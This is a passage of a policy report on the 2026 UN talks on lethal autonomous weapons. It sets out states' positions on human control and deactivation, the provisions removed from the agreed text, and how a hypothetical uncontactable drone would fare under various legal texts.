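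The ICRC takes a position between the two sides in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and its statement that week. It says people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, which they can partly do beforehand by limiting targets, time and area. It does not think the law always requires direct control of the weapon.

Delegates also argued about the chair's proposal to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the original phrase could suggest continuous control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could include a machine controlling itself. The United Kingdom liked the broader meaning because armed forces also control weapons through rules, procedures and technical limits.

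### What states agreed in September, and what they cut

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. States did not publish the agreed text immediately, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, but statements from before and after the adoption show much of what changed.

| Provision | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Use only against military objects | The chair's July draft had already dropped an earlier limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks |
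| Limits on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Limit on the number of engagements | The chair's proposal in the last week left it out, and several states asked for it back |
| "Human judgment and control" | Became "control and human judgment" |
| Changes to mission parameters | Still in the text hours before adoption, with "material" as the measure of an important change |

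In a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair explained why the paragraph on manufacture and transfer had been removed. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

Norway wanted a limit on the number of engagements because a weapon that must obtain new authorisation after, say, two attacks gives people a chance to notice a mistake before the third. Denmark welcomed the deletion of this limit. The chair's July draft and the proposals that followed kept a limit on the scale of an operation. Norway accepted that this would cover the number of attacks, but less explicitly.

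The clause on deactivation matters most for intervention. China proposed that developers should include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", partly because some small weapons switch themselves off when they lose their link. That wording would let developers decide whether a weapon needed any way to be stopped. The chair's list of changes on 3 September did not include removing the clause. But in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, so the chair's list does not establish the clause's final wording.

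According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also recorded shortly before the adoption that the group understood its definition to depend on a weapon's capability, not its purpose or main function. X-Drone's quadcopters can attack with or without a person's approval, so they would count as autonomous weapons even when a pilot approves each strike.

The definition exempts a weapon if people have already chosen the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified, but not if the weapon picks its own targets from a class, such as all tanks in an area. The Bumblebee would probably be exempt if it could only dive at the building its crew had marked. Article 57 would still apply, but the agreed measures on human control would not, even though the crew could not stop the weapon after the link failed.

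Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal duties and does not require constant human control. It also read the clause on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act on its own, including to defend itself, within limits a person has authorised.

### The review conference

The experts recommended that the convention's review conference endorse their text and decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to start negotiating a binding agreement. On 21 November 2026 it instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

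The expert group will draft the accord in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, states will not decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting ends. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a majority was not enough.

The table compares the main positions on binding rules and on human control. The American view of control is as Pakistan's delegate described it.

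| | Binding rules | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Wants a treaty that also bans autonomous weapons aimed at people | People must control the weapon's effects in each attack |
| Human Rights Watch | Wants a treaty that covers weapons aimed at people | People must be able to deactivate the weapon, and only they may change its targets and mission |
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms | People can give effect to their judgement directly or indirectly, including through measures taken before use |
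| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new limits | Important, but each state should choose its form |
| China | Supports developing rules by consensus within the convention | A core element, with ways to stop a weapon included "as needed" |

Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that existing law covers them. An accurate weapon may do less damage than an inaccurate one. But if each state chooses its own form of control, states have no common standard for judging whether one another's controls are adequate.

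The ICRC argues for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature because the status of other objects can change. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a tank remains a military object. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could safely target people, since some of them may be wounded or surrendering.

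Human Rights Watch wanted the draft to refer to both "human judgment" and "human control", and urged states to adopt it without weakening it. It was willing to leave its demand for a ban on targeting people to later negotiations.

An older part of China's position looks stricter. In a 2022 working paper, China listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: lethality, no human intervention during the whole task, no way to terminate its operation once it has started, indiscriminate killing, and learning that expands its abilities beyond what people expect. China described an acceptable weapon as one that people can suspend at any time.

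Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on such weapons would prohibit very little. It would not cover a weapon that nobody can stop if that weapon distinguishes between targets and does not learn. China's 2026 proposal on deactivation would let developers build such a weapon if they thought a stop mechanism unnecessary.

### A drone that nobody can recall

A hypothetical drone shows how much the texts differ in practice. It searches four square kilometres for tanks and attacks the first one it recognises. It has no communications link after launch and cannot change its search area or target type. If it finds nothing within ten minutes, it disables its warhead and lands.

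| Text | Would it allow the drone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Sometimes | The commander must judge before launch whether ten minutes without contact is acceptable |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, after senior review | It has limits on time and area, and ends its own mission |
| Senate committee text | Probably not | Nobody can supervise it or take manual control |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Yes | The timer satisfies "and/or", and the other limits are in place |
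| Ireland's proposal | Probably not | Nobody can act on a new judgement after launch |
| ICRC's proposed restrictions | Yes, in suitable conditions | Tanks are military by nature, and the drone does not search for people |
| China's 2022 criteria | Unclear | Nobody can suspend it, but it lacks other features of an unacceptable weapon |

Whether the drone satisfies the Senate text depends on whether every weapon must meet all of the requirements. A timer alone might count as a method of "termination", but it would not let anyone supervise the drone or fly it manually, so the drone would fail if all the requirements applied. Developers could add a radio link, but if jamming cut it just after launch, the drone would again have only its timer. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the link must work in combat or whether having one is enough.

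Under Article 57, where the weapon is used matters more than how it is designed. In a desert with no roads, the commander could reasonably expect no civilians to arrive within ten minutes. On the road in the earlier example, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one civilian vehicle will arrive in that time. That alone would not make the attack unlawful, since the vehicle might never come near a tank. But the commander would have to take the risk into account beforehand, because nobody could correct the decision later.

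A version of the drone that searched for ten hours could use the same timer and the same wording. In that time, about 30 civilian vehicles would pass through the area, and soldiers might abandon a tank or surrender beside it. The directive, the December draft and the ICRC's proposals all limit duration without setting a maximum. The ICRC considers this flexibility reasonable because the suitable period varies between attacks. Without a maximum in the text, the commander would have to rule out the ten-hour drone based on their own estimate.
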